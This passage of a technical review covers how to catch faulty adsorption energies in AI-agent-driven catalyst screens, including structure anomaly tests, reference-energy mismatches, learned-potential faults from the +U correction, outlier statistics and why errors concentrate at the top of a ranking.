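The DFT relaxations above produced 9,075 dissociated structures, 3,491 desorbed structures and 8,407 structures with a changed surface, and a structure can have more than one of these labels. Lan and colleagues repeat the test after every relaxation, including when DFT further relaxes a structure that a learned potential has already relaxed.

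The test does not detect an adsorbate that has moved to another site. The code can find these cases by comparing the surface atoms that the adsorbate was supposed to bond to with the ones it bonded to. The test can also miss an adsorbate that has sunk into the slab. A hydrogen atom, for example, is small enough to slip between metal atoms without breaking any of their bonds. Comparing the adsorbate's height with that of the top layer will reveal this.

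The code should also check the final forces. Catalyst-Agent stops a relaxation after 300 steps even if the forces are still large, and a molecule that is slowly drifting away may still be within the cutoff at that point.

The number of anomalies is a useful check on a learned potential. SchNet, an early potential, produced 40,639 changed surfaces, almost five times as many as DFT produced from the same starting structures. SCN-MD-Large, a better potential, produced 20,860 anomalies of all kinds, close to DFT's total. If a potential produces far more anomalies than DFT on a small sample, it is probably distorting the surfaces.

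### How the cutoff causes false alarms and misses

The covalent radii of carbon and copper are 0.76 and 1.32 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre), which add up to 2.08 Å. AdsorbML multiplies this sum by 1.5, so a CO molecule counts as attached to copper if its carbon is within 3.12 Å of a copper atom. *AdsMind* normally multiplies it by 1.30, which gives a cutoff of 2.70 Å. A molecule at 2.9 Å would count as attached in AdsorbML but detached in *AdsMind*. Lan and colleagues chose AdsorbML's wider cutoff to keep molecules that a weak attraction holds near the surface without a chemical bond.

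*AdsMind* also raises its factor to 1.45 when the adsorption energy is below −0.5 eV. This makes sense if the energy is right, but an energy that is wrongly below that threshold also makes the structural test more lenient. Keeping the two checks independent is safer.

Within a molecule, a strict cutoff causes false alarms. The radii of oxygen and hydrogen add up to 0.97 Å, about the length of the bond in OH, so with a factor of exactly 1, an intact OH group could count as broken after a slight stretch. *AdsMind* uses a factor of 1.35, which allows 1.31 Å. If the factor is too large, fragments that have separated but stayed close together still count as one molecule. Because the two lists must be identical, a flexible molecule that folds and gains a bond is also labeled "dissociated", even though nothing has broken.

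The surface comparison is the most lenient part. Neighboring atoms in copper are about 2.55 Å apart, and the wide cutoff for a copper pair is 3.96 Å, so two neighbors can move 1.4 Å further apart before the test counts the bond as broken. Smaller rearrangements pass, even if they change the energy by more than the screen's error tolerance.

A structure that passes the anomaly filter may still deserve a look, as a result from Chandrasekhar and colleagues shows. Their system found an OH adsorption energy of −4.40 eV on the (111) surface of cobalt gallate compressed by 2 percent, and −0.86 eV when aluminium also replaced a surface gallium atom. Both values passed the filter. The energy may have changed because the surface rebuilt itself in a way the filter allows, or because the few placements tried in one case missed a much deeper minimum. Either would make the comparison between the two surfaces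 meaningless.

No single cutoff avoids both kinds of mistake. A practical approach is to run the test twice, for example with factors of 1.3 and 1.5, and have a person look at the structures whose label changes.

### A detached molecule with a plausible energy

Take the invented slab from the section on settings, with an energy of −200.00 eV for the bare slab and −14.80 eV for a CO molecule. Suppose that the molecule starts in a poor position and drifts away until its carbon is 4.5 Å from the nearest copper atom. A faint attraction remains, and the slab and molecule together have an energy of −214.86 eV:

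E(adsorption) = −214.86 − (−200.00) − (−14.80) = −0.06 eV

This value passes a check for impossible energies. It also falls between −0.3 and 0.0 eV, one of the target ranges for CO that Rothfarb and colleagues gave their agents, so a screen with that target would record a hit. A check based on the neighbor graph, however, labels the structure "desorbed". The carbon and oxygen are 1.14 Å apart, well within their cutoff of 1.42 Å, so the molecule is intact, but the carbon is 4.5 Å from the copper, far beyond the 3.12 Å cutoff for that pair.

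Rothfarb and colleagues list CO adsorption energies for 28 metals, each embedded as single atoms in nitrogen-doped carbon. The values for nickel, copper, zinc and palladium are all −0.01 or −0.02 eV. These metals may hold CO very weakly, but the energy alone is not enough to tell a weakly held molecule from one that has left the surface.

A detached molecule gives an adsorption energy near zero only if the gas reference is that same molecule. The Open Catalyst datasets measure OH against a water molecule minus half a hydrogen molecule. A free OH radical lies about 2.9 eV above that reference, so a detached OH group would have an adsorption energy of about +2.9 eV. This makes targets with only one limit risky, because a detached adsorbate can meet them. Catalyst-Agent's carbon dioxide campaign required a hydrogen adsorption energy of at least 0.33 eV, with no upper limit. A hydrogen atom detached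 from the slab would have an energy of about +2.3 eV and would meet that condition unless the anomaly filter removed it.

### Sound structures that are not the lowest in energy

A structure can pass every test and still give the wrong adsorption energy because the molecule would bind more strongly elsewhere on the surface. This error always makes binding look too weak, so a surface that binds OH too strongly can appear ideal.

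If a share *p* of random placements ends up in the lowest intact structure, the chance that all *n* placements miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If *p* is 10 percent, five placements all miss it 59 percent of the time, and thirty all miss it 4 percent of the time. Catalyst-Agent's second round uses thirty placements instead of five, so it can expose a false hit, but it cannot recover a good material that the agent dropped in the first round because its binding looked too weak.

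Lan and colleagues measured how much the molecule's starting position matters. Researchers usually place the molecule at symmetric sites, such as on top of an atom or in a hollow. In the dataset's test set, calculations from an average of 56 such positions per combination of molecule and surface came within 0.1 eV of the lowest known energy in 88 percent of cases. In the validation set, which they built somewhat differently, symmetric sites alone succeeded in only 71 percent. Adding random positions raised the success rate steadily, though the last fifth of them added just 1.6 percentage points.

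That does not prove that about a hundred positions are enough, because the lowest energy from the full set counts as the right answer by definition. In roughly 5 to 13 percent of cases, good learned potentials followed by DFT found energies more than 0.1 eV below that lowest energy.

A language model can also propose promising positions for the molecule, to reduce the number of relaxations. In *Adsorb-Agent* (Ock, Meda and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o names the type of site, the atoms that should bond and the orientation of the molecule. A second module checks that the proposal is consistent, for example that a bridge site involves two surface atoms. Code then places the molecule in several matching positions, relaxes them with a learned potential and removes anomalies.

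On 20 combinations, Adsorb-Agent used on average 27 percent as many starting positions as a systematic search. Its energy was as low as the search's, to within 0.1 eV, in 84 percent of cases, and clearly lower in 35 percent. The results depended strongly on the system:

| System | Adsorb-Agent (eV) | Positions | Systematic search (eV) | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OH on platinum (111) | 0.99 | 7 | 0.99 | 54 |
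| CH₂CH₂OH on a gold–hafnium alloy | −2.76 | 28 | −3.76 | 78 |
| ONN(CH₃)₂ on a bismuth–titanium alloy | −3.45 | 33 | −2.44 | 139 |

A handful of well-chosen positions was enough for a small adsorbate on a pure metal, but either method could be off by 1 eV for large, flexible molecules on alloys, even with 139 positions. It is therefore better to add positions in batches until the lowest valid energy stops changing than to use a fixed number. A reasonable start is about thirty positions for a small adsorbate on a simple surface, and a hundred or more for a flexible molecule or a complex surface.

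### AdsMind and what its success rate measures

Adsorb-Agent gets no feedback on what happens to its proposals during relaxation. In the OH example, it proposed a hollow site and the molecule moved on top of a platinum atom, though the final energy was still right. *AdsMind* adds this feedback. A language model proposes a site and the atoms that should bond, and code rejects proposals that are inconsistent or repeat an earlier one. The code then tries several placements, picks the most promising one and relaxes it with a learned potential called MACE-MP-0. A neighbor-graph analysis shows where the molecule ended up and whether it is intact, and the model uses this result for its next proposal, with up to five attempts in total.

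The system was tested with four language models. It succeeded in all 80 runs on a set of 20 combinations, most of them on alloys, and in 245 of 248 runs (98.8 percent) on a more varied set of 62. With a single attempt and no feedback, the success rate on the larger set was 89.5 percent.

A run counts as successful here if it produces a valid energy for an intact molecule, even if that energy is not the lowest. A systematic search with the same potential found a lower energy than *AdsMind* in 8 of the 20 cases, or in 3 after the developers removed chemically invalid structures. For large molecules, the energy from *AdsMind* was sometimes about 1 eV too high. *AdsMind* needed about 4 relaxations per case, compared with 57 for the search.

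In single attempts, about two thirds of the intact molecules ended up bonded to a different set of surface atoms than planned. Most of the best results came from such cases, so discarding every molecule that changes site would remove many correct answers. When the developers stopped telling the language model about these site changes, the average energy changed by only about 0.02 eV, so most of the improvement over a single attempt probably comes from having several tries.

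### The dispute over wrong signs

*AdsMind* also compares both systems with its own DFT calculations on six of the 20 combinations. It reports that Adsorb-Agent got the sign of the adsorption energy wrong in three, while the paper's own system got all six right. For OH on platinum (111), for example, Adsorb-Agent gave +0.99 eV and DFT gave −2.59 eV.

Much of that gap probably arises because the two energies use different references. The DFT check measures OH against a free OH radical. Adsorb-Agent's learned potential was trained on Open Catalyst data, which use water and hydrogen as the reference. Subtracting about 2.9 eV converts +0.99 eV to the free-radical reference and gives roughly −1.9 eV, which has the same sign as the DFT value. Chandrasekhar and colleagues also treat +0.99 eV as the normal value for OH on this surface and set their target range around it. The explanation also fits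 the results for hydrogen atoms, where Adsorb-Agent was within 0.36 eV of DFT, as expected if both groups used hydrogen gas as the reference.

The DFT check used inconsistent settings. Its cutoff was 400 eV for the bare slabs and 520 eV for the slabs with adsorbates, and it included spin only when an adsorbate was present. Mixing cutoffs this way can make binding look too strong, though the size of the effect here is unknown.

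Even at face value, the comparison is limited because it covers six cases, comes from the developers of one of the two systems and involves two different learned potentials. The average error was 1.55 eV for *AdsMind* and 1.84 eV for Adsorb-Agent, both far too large for ranking catalysts. Switching from the small to the large version of MACE-MP-0 and changing some other settings shifted energies by 1.26 eV on average. The developers recommend confirming the energies with DFT. Anyone comparing adsorption energies from two sources should first check that both use the same gas reference.

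### Whether to discard, rerun or report

An anomalous energy should never enter the ranking, but the structure behind it may still be informative. The next step depends on what happened during the relaxation.

If the starting geometry was wrong, the agent should fix it and run the calculation again. If the molecule only moved to another site, the energy is valid and the agent should record it under the final site. But if the study compares particular sites, such as the two positions of CO on platinum, the agent needs to try the planned site again.

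If the molecule detached, the agent should try other orientations and a starting position closer to the surface. If it detaches every time, the agent should report "no binding found" without a binding energy. That result can be useful, for instance when the aim is to find a surface that does not hold hydrogen.

If the surface reconstructed, the bare slab may have been stuck in an unfavorable form. The agent can check this by deleting the adsorbate and relaxing the slab again from its new shape. If the energy is lower than that of the original bare slab, the new slab should become the reference for every adsorbate on that surface. If the slab returns to its old shape, the adsorbate caused the change, which may be a real chemical effect. Rothfarb and colleagues reduced the risk of a poor reference in advance for their carbon-based catalysts. They relaxed each bare structure twice, once flat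 and once with the metal atom raised by 0.6 Å, and used the lower energy as the reference.

Dissociation needs the most judgment. Relaxation moves atoms downhill in energy, so if a molecule breaks apart during it, there was usually no significant energy barrier to breaking. If the calculation is right, the molecule will probably break on the real surface too. This may be desirable, as when a catalyst has to split nitrogen, or it may leave fragments that block the surface. Relaxation with a learned potential can also break a molecule that DFT would leave intact, so for any promising material, a DFT relaxation from the same starting position is worth running.

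Another attempt can also change the result. All three failures of *AdsMind* on the larger set involved CH₂CH₂OH on potassium, where the molecule broke apart in every usable attempt by three of the four language models. The fourth model attached the molecule through its oxygen atom instead and found an intact structure. Even when an intact structure exists, the molecule may still break apart on the real surface, so *AdsMind* reports the best intact structure and adds a warning if it also found a broken one with lower energy.

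A screen can apply the same rule to every material. The tool behind Catalyst-Agent already returns the number of placements tried, the number of valid results and the number of anomalies. The harness should store these counts next to each energy, with the anomalies separated by type. It should mark a material as unresolved if only one or two placements gave valid results, or if a broken structure has a lower energy than the best intact one.

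## Checking the energies and the ranking

A relaxed structure can be the intended one and still have the wrong energy. The checks in this section are ordered roughly by how much computation they need, starting with the least. Most are simple arithmetic on results the screen already has, so code can apply them to every candidate, ideally before the agent chooses the next one. The University of Michigan's *DREAMS-OER*, an agent for oxygen-evolution screens that is still in development, accepts an unexpected result during the run and questions it only in the report. Because the agent chooses new candidates from earlier results, one wrong energy could misdirect hours of calculations.

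### Convergence flags and leftover forces

In a DFT relaxation, both the self-consistent loop and the relaxation can reach their step limits before converging. Code should read both convergence flags from the output, along with the largest force on any atom that is free to move. Atoms held fixed at the bottom of the slab don't count, because the relaxation doesn't remove the forces on them.

The leftover force also gives a rough estimate of the error in the energy. Near an energy minimum, an atom behaves as if it were on a spring. If the spring has stiffness *k* and a force *F* remains, the energy is too high by *F*²/2*k*. With a stiffness of 1 eV/Å², a force of 0.05 eV/Å means an error of about 0.001 eV, and a force of 0.5 eV/Å means 0.125 eV. The estimate fails for a molecule that is sliding or drifting, because the stiffness is so low that a small force can precede a large drop in energy.

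Unconverged results must be kept out of the ranking, but leaving them out of the statistics makes a method look better than it is. In *MatCalc*, Liu, Thakur and colleagues (2026) tested seven machine-learned potentials on 1,681 paths along which lithium ions move through crystals. On the paths where one potential failed to converge, the errors of the others were 30 to 50 percent higher than elsewhere, which suggests that the failures occur on harder paths.

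Convergence checks miss anything wrong with a calculation that finished properly, such as an unsuitable functional or the wrong magnetic state.

### Units and reference energies

Quantum ESPRESSO prints total energies in rydbergs and VASP prints them in eV. One rydberg is 13.606 eV. If an agent's script reads an adsorption energy of −0.07 rydbergs as −0.07 eV, a molecule that binds with 0.95 eV seems barely attached. The wrong value is physically reasonable, so a range check will not catch it. It is safer to store the unit with every number and use one tested function for all conversions.

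Running a well-known case through the whole pipeline tests the units and the gas reference together. For example, OH on platinum (111) should come out near 0.99 eV if the reference is water and hydrogen. A wrong reference shifts the energy of every candidate with the same adsorbate by the same amount. This doesn't change a ranking based on that energy alone, but a screen that selects candidates within a target range will select the wrong ones.

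Machine-learned potentials can also cause such a shift, because many of them were trained mainly on solids and describe gas molecules badly. *How accurate are foundational machine learning interatomic potentials for heterogeneous catalysis?* (Kempen, Cheula and Andersen, 2025) corrected for this by subtracting each potential's average error on a dataset before judging its adsorption energies. A user who has no DFT values to compare with can't make that correction, so errors in a real screen may be larger than the published ones.

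A known case does not reveal errors that affect only some materials.

### Physical range and sign

A limit of 10 eV in either direction is generous for the adsorption energies of small molecules and atoms, since the strongest bond between any two atoms, in carbon monoxide, takes about 11 eV to break. This limit would have excluded the published phosgene value of 142 rydbergs (about 1,930 eV) that Huang's *Towards grounded autonomous research* (2026) describes. One possible cause is a unit error, since 142 meV would be normal for a weakly bound molecule.

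Learned potentials also produce errors of this kind. Kempen and colleagues tested 80 of them and found that many had errors above 15 eV, and in extreme cases close to 100 eV, for molecules containing carbon or oxygen on surfaces with cobalt or nickel.

Errors small enough to pass a range check can still give the adsorption energy the wrong sign. An atom that has relaxed into a bonded position should have a lower energy than the same atom far from the slab, so its adsorption energy should be negative. This test requires measuring the energy against the free atom or fragment, because OH measured against water can have a positive energy even on a good catalyst.

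In *MLIP Detective* (Okuno, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent looked for faults in a potential called MACE-MPA-0 and applied this sign test to 14 metals with eight adsorbates each. In 27 of the 112 combinations, the relaxed system had a higher energy than its separated parts. All 27 were among the 40 combinations that pair one of eight particular metals with an adsorbate containing oxygen or fluorine. For instance, an oxygen atom on nickel sat at a normal distance of 2.05 Å from the metal, so a structure check would have passed it, but the system's energy was 3.09 eV above that of its separated parts.

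*Better without U* (Warford, Thiemann and Csányi, 2026) traces the fault to the +U correction in the training data. Several large training datasets follow the settings of the Materials Project, which apply this correction to vanadium, chromium, manganese, iron, cobalt, nickel, molybdenum and tungsten, but only if the simulated cell also contains oxygen or fluorine. The correction raises the computed energy. A potential trained on these data therefore predicts that the energy of nickel rises when oxygen comes near, which makes the bond too weak or even repulsive. Kempen and colleagues had suspected that magnetism caused the failures on cobalt and nickel. The agent's results make that less likely, because it found the same fault for molybdenum and tungsten, which are not magnetic.

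Liu and colleagues measured the size of the effect in the MatCalc tests. For O, OH, NO and CO on these eight metals, four potentials trained on such data had average errors of 3.1 to 5.8 eV. On all other combinations, they did about as well as potentials trained without the correction. The sign test missed 13 of the 40 affected combinations, probably because the energy of a strong bond can be off by several eV and still be negative. For example, if −5 eV becomes −1 eV, both the sign and the size look normal.

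The fault mostly affects metals and alloys. When Warford and colleagues placed fluorine on a slab made entirely of iron oxide, every potential they tried gave a binding curve of the right shape, because the correction applies to all the iron atoms both before and after the fluorine arrives. A screen of oxides for oxygen evolution is therefore less likely to be affected. But *Optimizing Cross-Domain Transfer for Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) also reports the problem for CO on single metal atoms in molecular complexes and for OH on metal nitrides.

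Sometimes the fault depends on a setting. The potential SevenNet-Omni, for example, has several output channels for different training datasets. Switching between two of them changed the average energy of the affected combinations by 4.8 eV and that of the others by only 0.02 eV. An agent could easily leave this setting at its default, so the harness should keep the channel fixed and record it with the other settings.

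### Outliers within a chemical family

Similar materials usually have similar adsorption energies, so a value far from the rest of its family is worth checking. Counting standard deviations from the mean is a poor way to find such values, because an extreme value pulls the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation. In the MatCalc tests, for example, MACE-MPA had an average error of 52.66 joules per square metre in surface energy, the energy per unit area needed to cut a crystal open. Nearly all of this error came from yttrium, without which the average was 0.14.

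The median absolute deviation (MAD) avoids this. It is the median of the values' distances from the family's median. Multiplying the MAD by 1.48 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the values follow a normal distribution. A common rule is to flag any value more than 3.5 scaled MADs from the median.

Suppose nine related alloys have OH adsorption energies of 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05, 1.10, 1.15, 1.25 and −2.00 eV. The median is 1.00 eV and the MAD is 0.10 eV, or 0.148 eV after scaling. The last value is 3.00 eV from the median, or about 20 scaled MADs, so the rule flags it. The ordinary method uses the mean, 0.69 eV, and the standard deviation, 1.02 eV. The same value is then only 2.6 standard deviations from the mean, which is within the limit of three. No value in a group of ten or fewer can be more than three standard deviations from the mean.

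The median absolute deviation (MAD) fails when more than half of a family has the same error. If a potential with the +U fault screens thirty nickel alloys for oxygen binding, all thirty energies are wrong in the same way, so none stands out. Comparing oxygen energies across many different metals helps, because nickel and the seven other affected metals would then stand out. A flagged value can also be a real exception, so it should be recalculated.

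### Residuals from known linear relations

The adsorption energies of related molecules tend to rise and fall together, which makes it possible to test each surface on its own. For oxygen evolution, the most useful residual is

r = G(OOH) − G(OH) − 3.2 eV

A residual far from zero suggests that one of the two energies is wrong, perhaps because OOH broke apart in a way the structure check missed. If both are wrong by the same amount, the errors cancel and the residual stays at zero.

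*Atom-by-atom design of metal oxide catalysts for the oxygen evolution reaction* (2023) gives a second relation, between the energies of OH and a single oxygen atom without corrections for vibrations and entropy: E(OH) = 0.5 × E(O) + 0.44 eV. An error of 0.5 eV in the oxygen energy therefore changes the expected OH energy by only 0.25 eV, which is easy to overlook.

This second relation can also break down for physical reasons. In *Spin-lattice coupling enables adaptive adsorption in magnetically-driven electrocatalysts* (2026), the oxygen energy on nickel oxyhydroxide surfaces varied widely depending on whether an iron, nickel or oxygen atom gave up the electrons, while the OH energy stayed nearly the same. The relation between OH and OOH also has exceptions. On some oxides, a neighboring oxygen atom stabilizes OOH, and the perovskites in the 2023 study were varied enough that some came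 close to the ideal energies.

A large residual is a reason to recalculate, ideally starting from several magnetic states. If the residual remains, the surface may be a real exception, and only such exceptions can have an overpotential below the usual limit.

### When a low overpotential proves an error

To save computing time, some screens don't calculate G(OOH) but set it equal to G(OH) plus 3.2 eV. This assumption makes the usual minimum overpotential of 0.37 V apply to every surface. If such a screen reports 0.25 V, the number must come from a mistake in the arithmetic, the data handling or the report, and the code can reject it without further calculation.

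A screen that assumes the relation between OH and OOH can't use the residual as a check, because it is zero by construction. The screen also can't find a surface that beats the limit. *DREAMS-OER* uses the relation and lists as a limitation that the relation may not hold for all sites.

*Rational design of nanoscale stabilized oxide catalysts for OER with OC22* (2023) first estimates the overpotential from the scaling relation, then calculates the OOH energy directly for surfaces with estimates below 0.75 V. After the direct calculation, an overpotential under 0.37 V no longer proves there is an error, but it still needs a careful look.

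### An error of half an electronvolt

The oxygen evolution example from the start had G(OH) = 0.9, G(O) = 2.5 and G(OOH) = 4.1 eV, with an overpotential of 0.37 V. If only G(O) changes, then over the range considered here

overpotential = 0.37 V + |G(O) − 2.5 eV| ÷ electron charge

If the true G(O) is 3.0 eV, the step from OH to O requires 2.10 eV and the overpotential is 0.87 V, which is poor. An error of −0.5 eV in G(O) would make this catalyst look as good as the relation allows.

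| True G(O) | Error | Computed G(O) | True overpotential | Computed overpotential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 eV | −0.5 eV | 2.5 eV | 0.87 V | 0.37 V |
| 2.5 eV | +0.5 eV | 3.0 eV | 0.37 V | 0.87 V |
| 2.5 eV | −0.5 eV | 2.0 eV | 0.37 V | 0.87 V |

The false hit in the first row can pass every check so far. The calculation may have converged, the value is physically normal, and the residual between OH and OOH is zero because neither energy changed. The overpotential is at the limit of 0.37 V, not below it.

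Someone will probably look at a false hit again, but in the other two rows, a good catalyst scores poorly and drops off the list, and normally nobody recalculates it. Even the 0.75 V cutoff, which leaves a wide margin above 0.37 V, would exclude the catalyst.

An error of 0.5 eV is not unusual either. Chatterjee and colleagues modeled errors in the adsorption energies as a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 eV, and concluded that the overpotential is a weak way to identify good catalysts. If the errors in the three energies are independent, an ideal catalyst would have a computed overpotential of about 0.9 V on average. It is that high because the overpotential depends on the largest of four steps, and random errors usually make the largest step larger. Errors on the same surface are often similar and partly cancel, so the real effect is probably smaller.

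### A second calculation with another method

The independent check that takes the least compute is a second learned potential, but it has to be trained on different data from the first. Peuch, Whiteside and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Transferability of General-Purpose Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials for Heterogeneous Catalysis*, tested eighteen potentials, and most were much less accurate when molecules containing oxygen interacted with tungsten, nickel, cobalt or molybdenum. Only one, which its developers had fine-tuned on data without the +U correction, did not get worse. Two of the other seventeen could therefore easily agree on a wrong energy.

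The next step up is a single DFT calculation on the structure that the potential found, with the atoms held still. This tests the energy but not the structure. When Kempen and colleagues used the potentials to relax a random tenth of their cases of formate on small oxide clusters, the errors generally grew, by a factor of 1.6 for one of the best potentials. Peuch and colleagues found smaller effects for simpler molecules on metals, where relaxing with the potential changed adsorption energies by 0.004 to 0.154 eV on average.

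The potential may also give the wrong site the lowest energy. Only nine of the eighteen potentials reproduced the order of sites that DFT gives for CO on copper and platinum, so it makes sense to run DFT on several of the lowest-energy placements for each finalist.

A full DFT relaxation from the original starting position takes the most compute and can reveal problems even when the final energy is correct. For CO on copper, the potential MACE-MPA-0 matched the measured adsorption energy to within 0.04 eV. But when Okuno and colleagues followed the molecule as it left the surface, the potential gave a barrier of 0.21 eV, compared with 0.02 eV from DFT. A molecule that starts outside this false barrier could get stuck there, and the screen would record it as detached.

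A DFT check that uses the same functional as the potential's training data tests how well the potential reproduces such calculations, but not whether the functional is accurate. Chandrasekhar and colleagues deliberately kept their DFT checks close to the settings of the OC20 dataset, with the RPBE functional and no spin polarization. None of the three materials they checked came from the oxygen-reduction campaign, where several candidates contained cobalt and spin would matter more.

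### Why errors collect at the top of a ranking

A hypothetical screen ranks 1,000 candidates to find the one with the highest score. The true scores are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 eV. The computed score is correct for 970 candidates. For the other 30, it includes a random error that is independent of the true score and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.5 eV.

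The computed scores of the faulty entries have a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 1.5²) = 1.53 eV. A cutoff of 0.70 eV is 2.33 standard deviations above the average for the sound entries, so 0.98 percent of them exceed it. It is only 0.46 standard deviations above the average for the faulty entries, so 32 percent of those exceed it. The shortlist therefore contains 970 × 0.0098 = 9.5 sound entries and 30 × 0.32 = 9.7 faulty ones, an error rate of 50 percent, compared with 3 percent in the full list.

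| Cutoff | Sound entries above it | Faulty entries above it | Share that is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 eV | 88 | 12 | 12% |
| 0.70 eV | 9.5 | 9.7 | 50% |
| 1.00 eV | 0.4 | 7.7 | 95% |

A stricter cutoff raises the share of faulty entries among those that pass, because hardly any material is truly that good but a large error can easily produce such a score. Almost none of the faulty entries above 0.70 eV would score that high without their errors. If better checks reduce the faulty entries from 3 percent to 1 percent of all entries, the faulty share above 0.70 eV falls from half to a quarter.

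The exact numbers depend on the assumptions. Errors would damage the shortlist more if they mostly raised scores than if they mostly lowered them. Real screens also have small errors in every entry. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 eV and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 eV, then on average 31 percent of a candidate's apparent lead over the mean is error (0.2² ÷ (0.2² + 0.3²)).

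Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, derive general limits for this effect. If a model's errors average zero and have a typical size σ, the score of the top-scoring of *N* candidates is too high by at most 2σ√(ln N) on average, and in some cases the error grows in proportion to σ√(ln N). For σ = 0.2 eV and 1,000 candidates, the upper limit is 1.05 eV. They also show that if a model greatly overrates a share *p* of candidates, the chance that one of these ranks first can be as high as roughly N × p, so in a screen of 1,000, an error that affects one candidate in a thousand can be enough to determine which ranks first.

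This affects which candidates to check when there is only enough budget to run DFT on some of them. In the example, a random sample of 20 candidates from the full list has a 54 percent chance of containing no faulty entry, which would make the list look free of errors. About ten of the roughly 19 candidates above 0.70 eV are faulty. Ma and Zhao therefore recommend checking the candidates that the model selects instead of a random sample. They tested this on choosing designs and settings for machine-learning models, where they knew every true score, not on catalysts. A measure based on checking the selected candidates tracked the quality of the search far better than the model's overall accuracy did.

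Checking the shortlist does not recover good candidates that errors have removed. To find those, the user also needs to recalculate a few of the discarded candidates, especially any that a check flagged.

### How a target range changes the result

Many catalyst screens look for an energy within a range instead of the highest value. Large errors then produce fewer false hits, because most of them put a candidate's energy outside the range. With the same 1,000 candidates and a range 0.2 eV wide around the average, about 253 sound entries and 1.6 faulty ones fall inside, so only 0.6 percent of the hits are faulty, compared with 3 percent of the full list. But about eight of the thirty faulty entries have true values inside the range, and the errors push nearly all of them out.

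The benefit shrinks if good materials are rare. For a range from 0.70 to 0.90 eV, there are 8.2 sound hits and 1.4 faulty ones, so 14 percent of the hits are faulty. Rankings by overpotential behave similarly, since overpotential measures how far a surface is from the ideal energies.

Small errors matter more when a screen accepts only a narrow range of energies. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 eV, a material whose true energy is in the middle of a range 0.2 eV wide has only a 38 percent chance of having its calculated energy fall inside it. Catalyst-Agent uses a range of this width for oxygen reduction. A screen can apply a wider range to energies from the learned potential and use the narrow one only after DFT.

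### How accurate learned potentials are on unfamiliar materials

Checking individual numbers does not remove the ordinary error of the potential. Recent tests on adsorption and surface reactions show how large that error is.

| Test | Potentials | Typical error against DFT |
|---|---|---|
| Kempen and colleagues | The best of 80, over several properties | 0.1 to 0.3 eV, with maximum errors of 0.2 to 2 eV |
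| Liu and colleagues | Three trained without the +U correction | 0.24 to 0.36 eV |
| Liu and colleagues | Four trained on mixed data | 0.86 to 1.10 eV |
| Schmid and colleagues | Two MACE potentials on seven datasets | 0.26 to 1.27 eV |

The last row comes from *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training* (Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer, 2026) and counts only relaxations that ended in a normal structure. One of the two potentials is MACE-MP-0, which *AdsMind* uses. Part of MACE-MP-0's error comes from the functional, since some of the seven datasets were calculated with a different functional from the training data.

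General rankings are a poor guide to choosing a potential. PET-OAM-XL ranked near the top of Matbench Discovery, a popular test of crystal stability, and Peuch and colleagues found it excellent for surface energies, but its average error for adsorption on metals was 0.77 eV, even excluding combinations affected by the +U correction. The three best potentials in their comparison were eSEN-30M-OAM, SevenNet-Omni-i12 and MACE-MH-1-OMAT, but the ranking changed from task to task. A better way to choose is to test two or three candidates against DFT on a dozen surfaces like those in the screen.

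A much simpler model may do better on a narrow task. Kempen and colleagues found that linear fits predicted the energies of transition states (the highest points along a reaction path) on pure and metal-doped zirconia about three times as accurately as the best potential. The comparison favors the fits because they came from the same DFT data, whereas the potentials had not been trained on these surfaces.

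Some tools estimate the error of each prediction, for example by measuring how different a structure is from the training data. Schmid and colleagues trained three kinds of these tools on large datasets and applied them to adsorption energies. Higher estimated uncertainty clearly accompanied larger errors on some datasets, with a rank correlation of up to 0.76 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly), but the correlation was negative on others. The estimates may help decide which candidates to recalculate first, but they should not serve as error bars, because their size was also unreliable on unfamiliar systems.

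### The error of the functional

Even an energy that matches DFT perfectly still carries DFT's own error. Kempen and colleagues cite errors of 0.2 to 0.3 eV or more, relative to experiment, for surface reactions calculated with the PBE, RPBE and BEEF-vdW functionals. Liu and colleagues found an average error of 0.36 eV for PBE on a collection of measured adsorption energies, and 0.32 eV for r²SCAN, a newer functional that requires more computation.

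The small gain from r²SCAN did not carry over to learned potentials. Potentials trained on r²SCAN data were off by 0.46 to 0.73 eV, and those trained on PBE data by 0.41 to 0.49 eV. Most of the extra error came from weakly bound molecules. Training a potential on a better functional therefore doesn't necessarily make it a better choice for adsorption.

If the functional shifts every candidate's energy by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, but candidates can still move into or out of the target range. Much of the error probably cancels between similar materials, but there is less reason to expect this between an oxide and a metal. Comparing calculated with measured values for a few materials, spread across the chemical families in the screen, can show whether the shift is the same for all of them. Without this comparison, candidates whose energies differ by only 0.1 or 0.2 eV are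 effectively tied, and their order in the agent's list means little.

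## Unread results and missing jobs in a long campaign

In a campaign with hundreds of jobs that depend on each other, some jobs fail and the agent may never look at the results of others. The final ranking then covers only part of what the user asked for. The best-documented case is DREAMS-OER, which extends the DREAMS agent of Wang and colleagues from single calculations to whole screens. It searches GNoME, Google DeepMind's database of roughly 381,000 predicted materials, for oxygen-evolution catalysts that are also stable, cheap and non-toxic. All the results the University of Michigan has published come from development runs. In mid-2026 the production screen was still running, and its developer, Wang (2026), listed the paper as in preparation.

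### How the campaign runs

For each candidate, the agent relaxes the bulk crystal, then chooses which surfaces to cut and which termination (the layer of atoms that the cut exposes) to use. It relaxes the slab, places an oxygen atom on one or more sites, relaxes again and computes the free energy. Then it decides whether to try more sites, go on to the next adsorbate or drop the candidate. The workflow has the same loop for OH and OOH, although the development runs used the scaling relation for OOH instead.

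One run took 656 steps, too many for a language model to keep in its conversation. DREAMS-OER therefore has an experiment log, a database with a row for every calculation. Each row lists the candidate, the job's type, cluster number and status, and the agent's reason for running the job. The agent can search and sort the log, for example to see how many OH jobs have finished for each candidate.

The harness also timestamps every step and shows the agent how much time has passed. In one run, with about 11 minutes left, the agent decided to skip a third screening round, finish what it could of the current one, run only selected OH calculations and keep time for the report. Wang says that the system completed a seven-hour study without overrunning. Stopping this way is sensible, but a candidate that the agent reached late may have no OH value only because time ran out, and the log should record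 that reason.

### Trusting an unexpected result until the report

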